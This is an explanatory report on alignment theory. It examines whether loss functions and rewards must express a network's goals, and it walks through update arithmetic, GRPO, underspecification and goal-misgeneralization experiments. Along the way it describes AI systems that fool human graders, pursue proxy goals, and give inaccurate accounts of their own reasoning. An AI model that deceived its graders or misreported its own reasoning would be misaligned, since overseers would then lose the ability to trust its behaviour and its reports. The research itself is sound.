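# The loss function as a chisel, and whether a training objective must embody the goals a network should pursue

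## The question and the terms it needs

Developers train a neural network by scoring its outputs and adjusting its internal numbers in response. AI alignment is the field that tries to make the resulting systems pursue what their designers intend. Some alignment researchers hold that the score must express the goal the finished network should have. Others treat the score as a tool for shaping the network and judge it by the network it produces.

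Dog training illustrates the difference. A trainer wants a dog to stand on its hind legs on command. The dog does not do this unprompted, so she first gives it a treat for lifting its front paws off the ground. The treat makes the dog more likely to lift its paws again, and she can then withhold treats until it does something closer to standing. Trainers call this method shaping. The alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, uses the example to point out that nobody involved values lifted paws for their own sake. The early treats are wrong as a description of what the trainer wants, but they work as a way of getting the dog to stand.

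### What training changes

A neural network is a large formula that turns numbers into numbers. The input might be the pixels of an image or text encoded as numbers, and the output a probability for each possible label or next word. The network's units, called neurons, sit in layers. Each neuron multiplies every signal from the previous layer by a number, the weight of that connection, and adds up the results. One neuron excites another if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Designers choose the network's layout, and training finds the weights.

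A loss function assigns a number to a network's output, and training lowers that number. For example, given a picture of a 7, a network that reads handwritten digits assigns some probability *p* to the label "7". A common loss is −ln *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1, so the loss grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. Language models use the same loss, applied to the next word of a text. After each sample of data, a gradient update slightly changes the network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss on that sample.

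Reinforcement learning works with a reward instead: a number given to an action or an answer, which makes similar behavior more or less likely. Here researchers call the network a policy, meaning a rule that turns situations into probabilities of actions. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, a teaching text, puts the task as a formula. Write τ for a sequence of situations and actions, R(τ) for the total reward it collects, and π for the policy. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected total:

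J(π) = E[R(τ)], with τ drawn by acting according to π.

In this formula, the people and the program searching for a policy do the maximizing. The search can select a policy that contains no representation of reward, much as a dog can learn to stand without understanding how treats train it. The formula therefore does not support OpenAI's statement that "the goal of the agent is to maximize its cumulative reward", or the sentence it gives as an example of ordinary usage, "The policy is trying to maximize reward". Since the same issues arise for losses and rewards, this report uses "training signal" for both.

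Training shapes a network's weights into circuits, parts of the network's computation that do an identifiable job. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a circuit as a set of features, such as detectors for curves or wheels, together with the weights that connect them. In an image classifier, they traced how detectors for wheels and windows combine into a detector for cars.

Language models have circuits too. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activates a representation of Texas and from there gets to Austin.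 When the researchers swapped Texas for California inside the network, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step to reach its answer. Their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so neither account is complete. But a loss for predicting the next word has no term for addition or state capitals. It scores only the model's output, and training built these mechanisms because they helped the model produce the right word.

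### Outer and inner alignment

Most of the debate uses vocabulary from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper first distinguishes what designers optimize a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a human searched through possible tools and picked one that did so, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Image classifiers are also optimized by a search, but generally don't perform one themselves.

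Training could also produce a network that runs its own search, predicting the results of several plans and picking the one that does best by some internal criterion. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its criterion the mesa-objective. The base objective is the criterion by which training selects among networks. Outer alignment is the problem of matching the base objective to what the programmers intend, and inner alignment is the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective.

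Strictly, then, inner alignment concerns only networks that search. That is too narrow for this debate, since a network can steer toward an outcome without an identifiable internal criterion. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, allow for goals that a network represents only implicitly, spread through its weights and activations. A more useful term is "learned goal", meaning whatever the trained network's decisions systematically promote, including in situations unlike its training. Inner alignment is then agreement between the learned goal and the training objective. When writers in this field say that a network "cares about" something, they usually mean that it has a learned goal, and the phrase need not imply any feeling.

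Two experiments that Ngo and colleagues recount show the gaps separately. In one, from 2017, people watched a simulated claw through a camera and rewarded it for grabbing a ball. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. The designers wanted a grasp, but the reward tracked the appearance of one, which is a failure of outer alignment. In the other, from 2022, an agent received reward for opening boxes, each of which took one key. Boxes outnumbered keys throughout training. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent competently went on collecting keys, most of which were now useless to it. The reward for opening boxes was what the designers intended, but the agent had learned something else that had worked just as well in training.

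### The three-step plan

Once alignment has two gaps, it is natural to set about closing one and then the other. Turner reconstructs the resulting plan from an interview with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who described developing an objective that captures what humans want and then building a system that has internalized it and does no other optimizing. Turner divides this into three steps:

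1. Write a loss function that captures what the designers want to a very high degree.
2. Train the network on that loss function.
3. Get the network to care exclusively about optimizing that objective.

Turner presents this as a pattern that most alignment plans share in whole or in part, not as Christiano's favorite plan. Christiano's own standard is a little looser than the list suggests. Commenting on a draft, he said it would be enough for the reward to correlate with what humans want across the situations the agent can reach, so that the agent cannot predict where the two diverge.

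The last step makes the first demanding. If a capable network pursues only its score, it has reason to take advantage of any scoring mistake it can find. The plan therefore needs robust grading, which is scoring that stays correct even when a capable system searches for ways to exploit it.

Christiano raised a second oddity in the interview. Designers write down an objective to rank systems or reward behavior, while the network is supposed to end up with an objective that it holds and acts on. The plan treats these as the same, or nearly the same, but it is not obvious that a good way of scoring behavior is also a good goal for a powerful system to pursue.

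Hubinger himself later objected, in a remark that Turner quotes, that the two terms assume one route to alignment, in which designers first look for a loss function that is itself aligned and then try to train a model that optimizes it. He thought this was probably "our biggest mistake" in formulating the terminology. His essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, still has sections on outer and inner alignment.

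### The chisel and the statue

In an essay published in December 2022, Turner objects to every step of the plan. The essay's central image is that loss functions chisel circuits into networks, and that "the chisel doesn't have to also look like the finished statue". Each update strengthens some computations in the network and weakens others, and the designers should care about which circuits the network has after many updates. On this view, a treat for lifted paws is a good signal if it leads to a dog that stands on command. It also follows that a loss function which states the goal perfectly is a bad one if training on it produces the wrong circuits.

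Turner agrees that, other things equal, designers should reward an AI for doing good things and penalize it for doing bad ones. For chess, where a win is easy to define and check, he would simply reward winning. But he thinks that when such rewards help, they do so because of the computations they reinforce, and that "representing" what someone wants adds no further benefit.

Turner also concedes that nobody can yet say with much confidence which signals produce which circuits, and calls this the bottleneck of the whole alignment problem. This is a serious concession, because a sculptor knows roughly what a blow of the chisel will do. In a dialogue in the essay, an imagined opponent argues that designers have far more control over the reward function than over what a network learns to value. Turner agrees but denies that this favors the three-step plan, because getting a network to care about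 exactly one written objective would also take precise control over its circuits. The reply seems right, but it shows only that the plan faces the same difficulty, not that the chisel view can overcome it. To his credit, Turner says he would become more pessimistic about understanding how loss shapes networks if about a year passed without experimentally verified insights that depended on the new way of thinking.

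In "AGI safety from first principles" (2020), Richard Ngo described the objective function as the most powerful of several tools for aligning an AI, alongside the choice of architecture, learning algorithm and training environment. In the passage that Turner quotes, Ngo says the tool is powerful because samples drawn from the objective function shape an agent's motivations, and he denies that the function defines them. He concluded that researchers should worry less about what the extreme optima of an objective look like. Turner went further in July 2022 with "Reward is not the optimization target", which grew out of conversations with the researcher Quintin Pope. He argued that reward reinforces computations, and that agents trained with it will probably not have reward as their main aim. The December essay turned the argument into advice for designers.

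How much of this was new is debatable. Hubinger and colleagues had already observed in 2019 that after training, a network's actions no longer depend on the base objective. Turner mainly added the recommendation to stop looking for an objective that would be safe for a network to maximize.

### Three questions

Disputes about the chisel tend to run together three questions that can have different answers.

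1. Does the training signal define the network's goal?
2. Does the network come to pursue the signal?
3. Must designers choose a signal that expresses their goal?

It is easy to show that the signal does not *define* the goal. If someone deleted the reward code after the last update, the trained network would behave exactly as before. Turner relays an example from Pope about GPT-3, an early large language model whose training loss measured how badly it predicted text. A user can easily prompt GPT-3 to help select hard examples for future training, and its actions then systematically fail to minimize its prediction error. This would be paradoxical if low prediction error were GPT-3's goal by definition, but it is to be expected from a system that learned to continue many kinds of text.

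Whether a network comes to *pursue* its training signal is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between networks. Similarly, some dogs trained with treats end up watching the trainer's pocket and ignore the command when the pocket is empty. A language model is typically trained on a good deal of text about rewards and graders before it is first rewarded, so it has the concepts it would need to pursue reward. Only experiments can show how often training turns those concepts into a goal.

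Whether designers *must* express their goal in the signal is a question of strategy, and the other answers bear on it without settling it. If networks reliably came to pursue their training signals, any error in the signal would become an error in the learned goal, and designers would have little choice but to get the signal right. If networks never did, designers would be free to reward lifted paws, but the most effective signal for some tasks might still be one that expresses the goal directly, as in chess. So a reader can accept Turner's claims about reward and still doubt his claims about design.

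### Four things "loss" can mean

Some of the confusion comes from the word "loss". In an earlier piece that he quotes in the December essay, Turner distinguishes four ways people talk about loss.

In one sense, "loss function" means the physical computation that runs on a machine during training and feeds into the updates. "The loss function updated my network" uses the term this way. If a bug makes the program return zero for every tenth image, the physical loss includes the bug.

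"Loss function" can also mean a mathematical function, such as −ln *p*, which is smooth for every *p* above zero and reaches zero only when *p* is 1. Theorems about learning concern functions like this, rather than the code that computes them, which can contain bugs.

People also speak of a loss that represents a goal or is "aligned with" it, as when someone asks for a loss function aligned with writing good novels. Turner finds at least three things this could mean. The first is that a system can reach a low loss only by actually writing a good novel. The second is that, in some idealized version of the learning problem, text of the kind found in good novels gets the lowest loss. The third is that training on this loss yields a model that readily writes good novels when prompted. The third can be true without the first. Scores from a panel of critics could work as a chisel, training a model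 to write fine novels, without being robust grading, because some strange text might still fool the critics into giving it top marks.

Finally, the phrase "an agent that cares about its loss" is also ambiguous. Such an agent might want the loss value stored in the computer's memory to be low, in which case it could get what it wants by overwriting that value. Or it might want its predictions to match what happens, in which case studying the world would help and overwriting the value would not.

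Turner would keep the physical and mathematical senses, ask anyone who says that an agent cares about loss to specify what it cares about, and drop talk of representing goals. He would instead have designers describe the cognition they want in the network and explain how the loss function would produce it. Dropping such talk entirely seems too strict, because "training on this loss yields a model that writes good novels" is a clear claim that an experiment could test. But this is a claim about how the training signal changes a network's weights, which nobody can determine from the loss function alone.

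## How a loss or reward changes a network's weights

The chisel metaphor fits a training signal only if the signal affects the network solely by changing its weights. This is true of the most common training methods, as the arithmetic of a single update shows.

### One step of supervised training

In supervised training, every example comes with the right answer: a picture of a 7 with the label "7", or a stretch of text with the word that follows it. The training program runs the network on the example, computes the loss, and then changes all the weights by one rule:

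new θ = old θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, written as a list, and L is the loss on the sampled example. The gradient ∇L is a list of the same length. For each weight, it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly and the others stayed the same. The learning rate η is a small positive number that the designers choose. Suppose a weight is 0.80, the loss rises at a rate of 2 per unit of that weight, and η is 0.01. The weight becomes 0.80 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.78, and this change alone lowers the loss by about 0.04.

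With the loss −ln *p*, the size of the push depends on how wrong the network is. A classifier computes a raw score for each label before converting the scores to probabilities, and the slope of the loss with respect to the right label's score is *p* − 1. The upward push on that score is therefore 0.1 if the network gives "7" a probability of 0.9, and 0.9 if it gives "7" a probability of 0.1. The program then works backward through the layers to find how much each weight contributes to that score.

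The only information the update rule uses about the loss function is its slope at the network's current weights, on the current example. The rule does not include the lowest value the loss could take or whatever strange output might attain it. This is the mathematical basis for Ngo's advice to worry less about the extreme optima of an objective.

### One step of policy-gradient learning

In reinforcement learning nobody supplies the right answer. The policy acts, and a grader scores what it did. Policy-gradient methods, which are now central to training language models after they have learned to predict text, turn the score into an update like this:

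new θ = old θ + η R ∇log π(a | s)

Here s is the situation, a is the action the policy took, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave that action. For a language model, s is the prompt plus the text so far, and a is the next token (a word or part of one). The last factor, ∇log π(a | s), lists how fast the logarithm of that probability would rise as each weight increases. R is the reward. The update makes the action more likely in that situation if R is positive, makes it less likely if R is negative, and leaves the weights unchanged if R is zero.

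The logarithm appears because the gradient has to be estimated from samples. The goal is to raise the expected reward, which is the sum of π(a | s) R(a) over all possible actions. Its gradient is the sum of R(a) ∇π(a | s), but a language model has too many possible answers to compute this sum directly. Because ∇π equals π ∇log π, the sum equals the average of R ∇log π over actions drawn from the policy, so one sampled action gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the gradient. The resulting algorithm, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) works through the derivation for text generation.

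When R is 1, this update is identical to a supervised step with the loss −ln π(a | s), where the action the policy took is treated as the correct label. A reward of 2 doubles the step and a reward of −1 reverses it. So the reward scales the update and sets its sign, while the action and the network's current weights determine the line along which the weights move. The program never differentiates the grader, so the grader can be a person, a set of software tests or a coin toss.

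The policy computes its probabilities from s alone and has already acted by the time the grader produces a number, so the reward is not an input to the policy either. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner points out that the network would come out the same if one overwrote the reward function's code after each update and restored it before the next. There are exceptions. A game may display its score on screen, which makes the score part of s. Networks called Decision Transformers take reward as an explicit input, and some planners consult a reward model while they act.

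### Rewards relative to a group

Many developers now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The program samples several answers to the same prompt and replaces each answer's reward with its "advantage". *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping* writes this, for answer i with reward rᵢ, as

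Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and the advantage then takes the place of R in the update.

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is about 0.43 by the formula in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026). The advantages are about 1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for each of the others. Adding 100 to every reward leaves these advantages unchanged, because the mean also rises by 100 and each reward's difference from it stays the same. An answer with a reward of 100 now becomes less likely, even though an answer with a reward of 1 became more likely before. This would be very odd if rewards were a kind of pay, but it is unsurprising if they are only a means of computing updates.

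If all four rewards are equal, every difference from the mean is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs set the advantages to zero by convention. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the rewards then contribute no gradient, leaving only a separate penalty if the designers use one to keep the policy close to an earlier version of itself. For example, if a model gets a hard problem wrong on all four attempts, the grader correctly gives four zeros, and the network learns nothing from them.

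GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, as Mishra and colleagues prove, so a decisive step of reasoning and the filler around it receive equal credit. They call this a failure of credit assignment. Its effect is mostly noise, because a filler word that makes no difference to the outcome appears in good and bad answers alike, and over many samples the increases and decreases in its probability cancel out. But training uses a finite number of samples, so some filler will become more likely by chance.

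Finally, a situation that never comes up in training contributes nothing to any update, because both formulas include only sampled situations. Even if a designer specifies exactly the right reward for such a situation, that reward has no effect on the network. The network's behavior there can still change, because updates from other situations change the weights it uses in this one.

### A correct reward with an unwanted effect

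A very small policy is enough to show how this happens. An agent in a game must go left or right, and the designers want it to go to a coin. It goes right with probability

π(right) = sigmoid(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. The feature x₁ is 1 when the coin is to the right and −1 when it is to the left. The feature x₂ stands for something else about the level that goes with "rightward", perhaps the direction in which the scenery runs, and it is stronger: it always equals 3. Both weights start at zero.

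In the first level the coin is on the right. The policy has a 0.5 probability of going right. It does so and gets a reward of 1. For a sigmoid policy, the gradient of log π(right) is (1 − π(right)) times the features, so it is 0.5 × (1, 3) = (0.5, 1.5). With a learning rate of 0.1, the update gives w₁ = 0.05 and w₂ = 0.15.

If the coin is now on the left, x₁ = −1 and the policy computes 0.05 × (−1) + 0.15 × 3 = 0.40. The agent therefore goes right, away from the coin, with probability 0.60, up from 0.50 before the update. Yet the reward was correct, because the agent had reached the coin, as the designers wanted.

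More training with the coin always on the right makes the policy more likely to go right even when the coin is on the left. Every update is a multiple of (1, 3), so w₂ stays three times as large as w₁. By the time the policy goes right with probability 0.99 in training, it also goes right with probability 0.98 when the coin is on the left. Penalizing the wrong action doesn't help either, because if the policy had gone left in that first level and received a reward of −1, the update would have been the same.

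A different level does help. Suppose that after the first update the coin is on the left, and the agent goes left and gets a reward of 1. The weights become about 0.11 and −0.03, and the policy now goes right with probability 0.51 when the coin is on the right and 0.45 when it is on the left. The reward rule has not changed. But this update happens only if the agent goes left, which it does with probability 0.40. If it goes right, it gets no reward and plain REINFORCE makes no update.

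### When reward enters a prediction

Not every method uses reward as a multiplier. In Q-learning, a network estimates the total future reward that would follow each available action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After each move, the program compares the network's estimate with a target:

target = R + γ × (highest estimate in the next situation)

The discount γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a network playing Pac-Man estimates the value of moving left at 2. The move eats a dot worth 1, and the network's highest estimate for any next move is 5. If γ is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and a gradient update moves the estimate from 2 toward 5.5.

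In Turner's account of a whole training run, the network runs into ghosts, which carry negative reward, and dots, which carry positive reward. It comes to predict different values for the actions that led to each. With enough exploration, it chains these predictions together until it gives high values to actions that do let it survive and eat. Turner then describes the same process as a series of physical changes to a machine's state, and concludes that here too the network never receives the reward or the reward function as input.

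That is true of the network's inputs, but Q-learning differs from policy gradients in what the network learns to output. If someone adds 100 to every reward, GRPO makes the same updates, while a Q-network has to learn to output much larger numbers. Those numbers are estimates of reward, and at every move the agent picks the action with the largest one. A Q-learning agent therefore maximizes its own estimate of reward, which can be wrong in new situations and would keep guiding the agent if someone switched the reward off.

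Some policy-gradient methods fall in between, because they train a second network, the critic, to predict reward and use its predictions to compute the updates. Commenters on Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* noted that the critic learns directly from rewards and that in many systems it shares weights with the policy. When they share weights, learning to predict reward can change the policy's circuits. GRPO has no critic, so in that respect it fits the chisel metaphor more closely.

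### Reward as selection

Ringer's post (2022) restates Turner's argument about reward in simpler terms. People often explain reinforcement learning by comparing it to a dog that learns to sit because it likes biscuits. Ringer objects that in the basic algorithm the model never "gets" anything. It acts, a separate program works out how good the actions were, and gradient descent changes the parameters to make good actions more likely. He compares this instead to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest, which produces a dog that sits on command without any dog ever getting a biscuit. He concludes that reward selects parameters and should not be thought of as an incentive.

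Selection helps explain results such as agents in the video game CoinRun running to the right when the coin is elsewhere. In training, the coin was always on the right, so rewarding the agent for reaching it selected equally for "go to the coin" and "go right". Ringer also uses the idea to split the worry that models will deceive human graders because they want reward into two possibilities, which would call for different remedies. Graders may mistakenly approve of deceptive behavior, so that training makes it more common whether or not the model has any goal. Or training may build a goal that correlates with reward, and the model deceives people to achieve it.

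Commenters pointed out that the breeding analogy also has a flaw. Gradient descent alters one network in small steps, rather than surveying all possible networks and keeping the ones with the highest reward. A network that would score very well may therefore be out of reach if everything near it scores badly. Ringer accepted the distinction between claiming that a model would score highly and claiming that training is likely to produce it, and the second claim is still open. Another commenter defended the analogy of training a dog with biscuits. The biscuit goes to the dog's stomach, not its brain, but its taste sets off changes in the brain that make sitting more likely. This is closer to gradient descent than breeding is, since a single learner changes over time.

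Ringer goes too far when he says that, because the model doesn't even see the reward, its learned goal obviously won't be to get more of it. A policy can act on things it has never received as input, and a language model learns about graders from its training text. The update formula shows that the policy doesn't receive the reward as input, but the policy could still have learned to predict the reward or aim for it.

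### A Newtonian approximation

Even if reward only scales updates, saying that training maximizes reward can be a useful approximation, according to a comparison Turner reports from Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. Engineers calculate the path of a ball with Newtonian mechanics, though quantum mechanics is more accurate, because Newton's laws are much easier to use and the error is tiny. Shah likens the claim that "training optimizes the network to get lots of reward" to Newtonian mechanics. The more accurate description is that rewards and losses supply a sequence of gradients, computed on the data the network actually encountered, and that each gradient changes how the network generalizes, but this description is harder to reason with.

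Turner complains that when he explains the more detailed theory, other researchers treat it as one school's opinion instead of recognizing that their own shorthand approximates it. According to Turner, Shah answers them that their abstraction leaks and that they should be "sharply aware of that fact".

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes what training maximizes. Let *p* be a model's success rate on a prompt. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), with large groups GRPO in effect maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √*p* rather than the average of *p*. The slope of that function is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 2 when *p* is 0.5 and about 10 when *p* is 0.01 or 0.99. A small improvement on a prompt that the model almost always fails or almost always solves therefore counts about five times as much as the same improvement on one it solves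 half the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO, a version that removes this bias by dropping the division. Both versions reach their maximum when the model solves every prompt, but training usually stops before that, and what the model has become good at by then may depend on the version.

The approximation works best for predicting scores in training. For the two-feature policy, "training maximizes reward" correctly predicts that the agent will end up going right in nearly every training level. It doesn't predict what the agent will do when the coin is on the left, and anyone who reads it as "the agent wants the coin" will wrongly expect the agent to go left.

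The approximation is good enough for chess, where Turner would simply reward wins. The whole board is visible and a program can check who won, so nobody needs a theory of which circuits a reward for capturing a queen would build. A system that plays a great many games against itself also meets positions much like those it will face later, so its behavior is less likely to differ from what its training score would suggest. An assistant that answers strangers' questions is in a worse position, because its graders make mistakes and people will bring it problems that its training never contained.

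The word "maximize" can also be used harmlessly. A commenter on Turner's later essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* suggests that reinforcement learning maximizes reward in the same sense that training on text minimizes prediction error. The network learns heuristics that happen to do well by that measure, and it doesn't need to reason about the measure.

### Does reward reinforce the computation behind an action?

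Turner writes that if an agent gets a reward for tidying up trash, the update strengthens and generalizes the computations that led it to do so. This popular shorthand for the finer theory is more accurate than talk of maximizing, but it doesn't quite match the formula. The gradient gives the weight changes that would most readily make the action more likely, with no record of why the policy took it.

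The coin example shows the difference. If the policy starts with weights w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0, it decides entirely by where the coin is, as the designers want. When the coin is on the right, the policy goes right and gets a reward of 1. The update raises w₁ by about 0.04 and w₂ by about 0.11, so the weight that had no effect on the decision grows about three times as much as the one that determined it. Although the policy acted correctly for the intended reason and the reward was correct, the update makes it more likely to go the wrong way when the coin is on the left. The probability that it goes right in that case rises from 0.38 to 0.45.

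In a deep network, the shorthand is often more accurate than in this example. When a typical neuron outputs zero on some input, it has no effect on the answer and the update doesn't change its weights, so training cannot strengthen a computation that isn't running. When a circuit already drives the output, small changes inside it have large effects, so its weights have large gradients. But a part of the network can be active without being responsible for the action, as x₂ was. More exactly, reward strengthens whichever active parts can most easily make the action more likely, which often, but not always, include the ones that produced it.

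The shorthand is close to literally true for reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The reasoning tokens are themselves actions, and GRPO gives them the same advantage as the answer. A positive advantage therefore makes the model more likely to write that reasoning again, however it changes the underlying computations.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated answers from the network that produced them by training two checkpoints, or saved versions, of the open language model OLMo-2 on the same answers. One checkpoint came from the end of the model's general training on text, and the other from slightly later, after it had begun training on more carefully chosen data. Each checkpoint wrote answers to arithmetic problems, and the researchers assigned the rewards at random. They then trained both checkpoints on each set of answers with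 the same rewards, 16 times for each combination. Training on the earlier checkpoint's answers raised accuracy by an average of 0.6 percentage points for the earlier checkpoint and 4.5 for the later one. Training on the later checkpoint's answers raised it by 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively.

On average, the later checkpoint learned more from the earlier one's answers than the earlier one learned from its own. A different network had computed those answers, so the updates could only strengthen whatever made the same tokens more likely in the later checkpoint. The runs varied widely, however. The later checkpoint started at 13.5% accuracy, and its best run on the earlier one's answers ended at 80%, which means that many of the other runs gained little or lost accuracy.

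The effect of a reward also depends on the input. In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens and again gave random rewards. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Random rewards carry no information about arithmetic, so the improvement in the best runs had to come from abilities the model already had, and the instruction was enough to elicit them.

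## Why one loss can produce different circuits

Different settings of a network's weights can fit the training data equally well and still give different answers on other inputs. The loss does not distinguish between these settings, so something else must determine which one training produces. Scientists face the same problem, called underdetermination, when two theories fit all the data collected so far.

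A network's starting weights can determine which of several zero-loss solutions it learns. Suppose a network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in every training example both features equal 1 and the correct output is 1. With the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², every pair of weights that sums to 1 has zero loss. The loss has the same slope for both weights, so each update changes them by the same amount. Training from (0, 0) therefore ends at (0.5, 0.5), while training from (0.8, 0) ends at (0.9, 0.1) and training from (0, 0.8) ends at (0.1, 0.9). On a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the three networks output 0, 0.8 and −0.8.

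In that case the networks differed because their initial weights differed. The strength of the features also affects which circuit forms, which is why the scenery outweighed the coin in the two-feature policy described earlier. Designers also often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. In the three networks, it gradually removes any difference between w₁ and w₂, so they all end up close to (0.5, 0.5) wherever they started.

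### Identical scores, different behavior

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which are examples from the same source set aside for testing. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, from different random seeds. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary test images but differed more on deliberately degraded ones. They say the initial weights and the schedule of step sizes can determine which model a developer gets, even though the developer can't tell from the held-out score.

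An earlier experiment with language found a much wider spread. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on general text. They trained each copy further to judge whether the first of two sentences implied the second. The copies started with the same BERT weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

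On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then used a harder test, designed to catch shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. Under this shortcut, "The doctor was paid by the actor" would wrongly imply "The doctor paid the actor". On examples that swapped subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across copies. Guessing would score 50%, so a copy that scored 0% was applying the shortcut every time. The shortcut must work on most of the standard test, since copies that relied on it did as well there as the others.

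Small differences between runs can come from which examples happen to be in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT, on a different task. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of error rates across runs was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 on the whole population of possible examples. For the larger model the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality. A range from 0% to 66% is far too wide to come from the choice of test examples.

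But the 100 copies also had a lot in common. They all labeled the same 6,526 of the 9,815 standard test examples correctly and the same 526 incorrectly. On the harder test, they were reasonably consistent in five of the six main categories. So chance affected a few things the copies learned, such as whether to use word order when the words themselves overlap, but left most of what they learned unchanged.

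### CoinRun and goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied agents that keep their skills in a new situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal. For example, an agent might jump over every obstacle on its way to the wrong place. Their paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls this goal misgeneralization and distinguishes it from ordinary incompetence, in which an agent loses its skills and might get stuck when the scenery changes.

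Their best-known example is CoinRun, the video game mentioned earlier in which agents ran right even when the coin was elsewhere. A program generates a new level each time, and the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right end of the level.

An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so its score should be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude program that picked at random among three ways of moving right. The agent's small advantage may come just from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping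 against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

"Go right" and "go to the wall" both fit that behavior, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. Its critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. So the same reward, in the same training run, had produced two different proxies for the coin: moving right in the policy and being near the wall in the critic.

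In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward did not favor color over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and its learning algorithm. They report that behavior in their experiments was consistent across random seeds. In BERT, by contrast, the seed mattered a great deal. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn proxies because these are often easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they depend on simpler features or because they provide more frequent feedback.

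Misgeneralization in CoinRun was fairly easy to reduce. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it, and a larger share helped more. The reward function stayed the same. A maze experiment was less encouraging. Researchers trained one agent with cheese in the upper right corner, and others with the cheese placed anywhere in increasingly large regions around that corner. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

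### When a proxy goal can survive training

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when an imperfect proxy can survive training. In one of their examples, a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". They call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is perfect at the proxy falls more than a fixed amount C short of the best possible reward. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training. Training is never perfect, so suppose it stops at a policy whose average reward is within ε of the maximum.

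Their first theorem is that if α is no larger than ε, a policy that is perfect at the proxy can meet this standard. Such a policy loses nothing on the other levels, and since rewards run from 0 to 1, it loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If 1% of the training levels are distinguishing and a loss of 0.02 is acceptable in training, then a mouse that always goes to the corner meets the standard. Now suppose that 95% of the levels it encounters after training are distinguishing and that C is 0.8. By the theorem, it can then fall more than 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 short of the best possible average. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find this policy, because that depends on what the network learns most easily.

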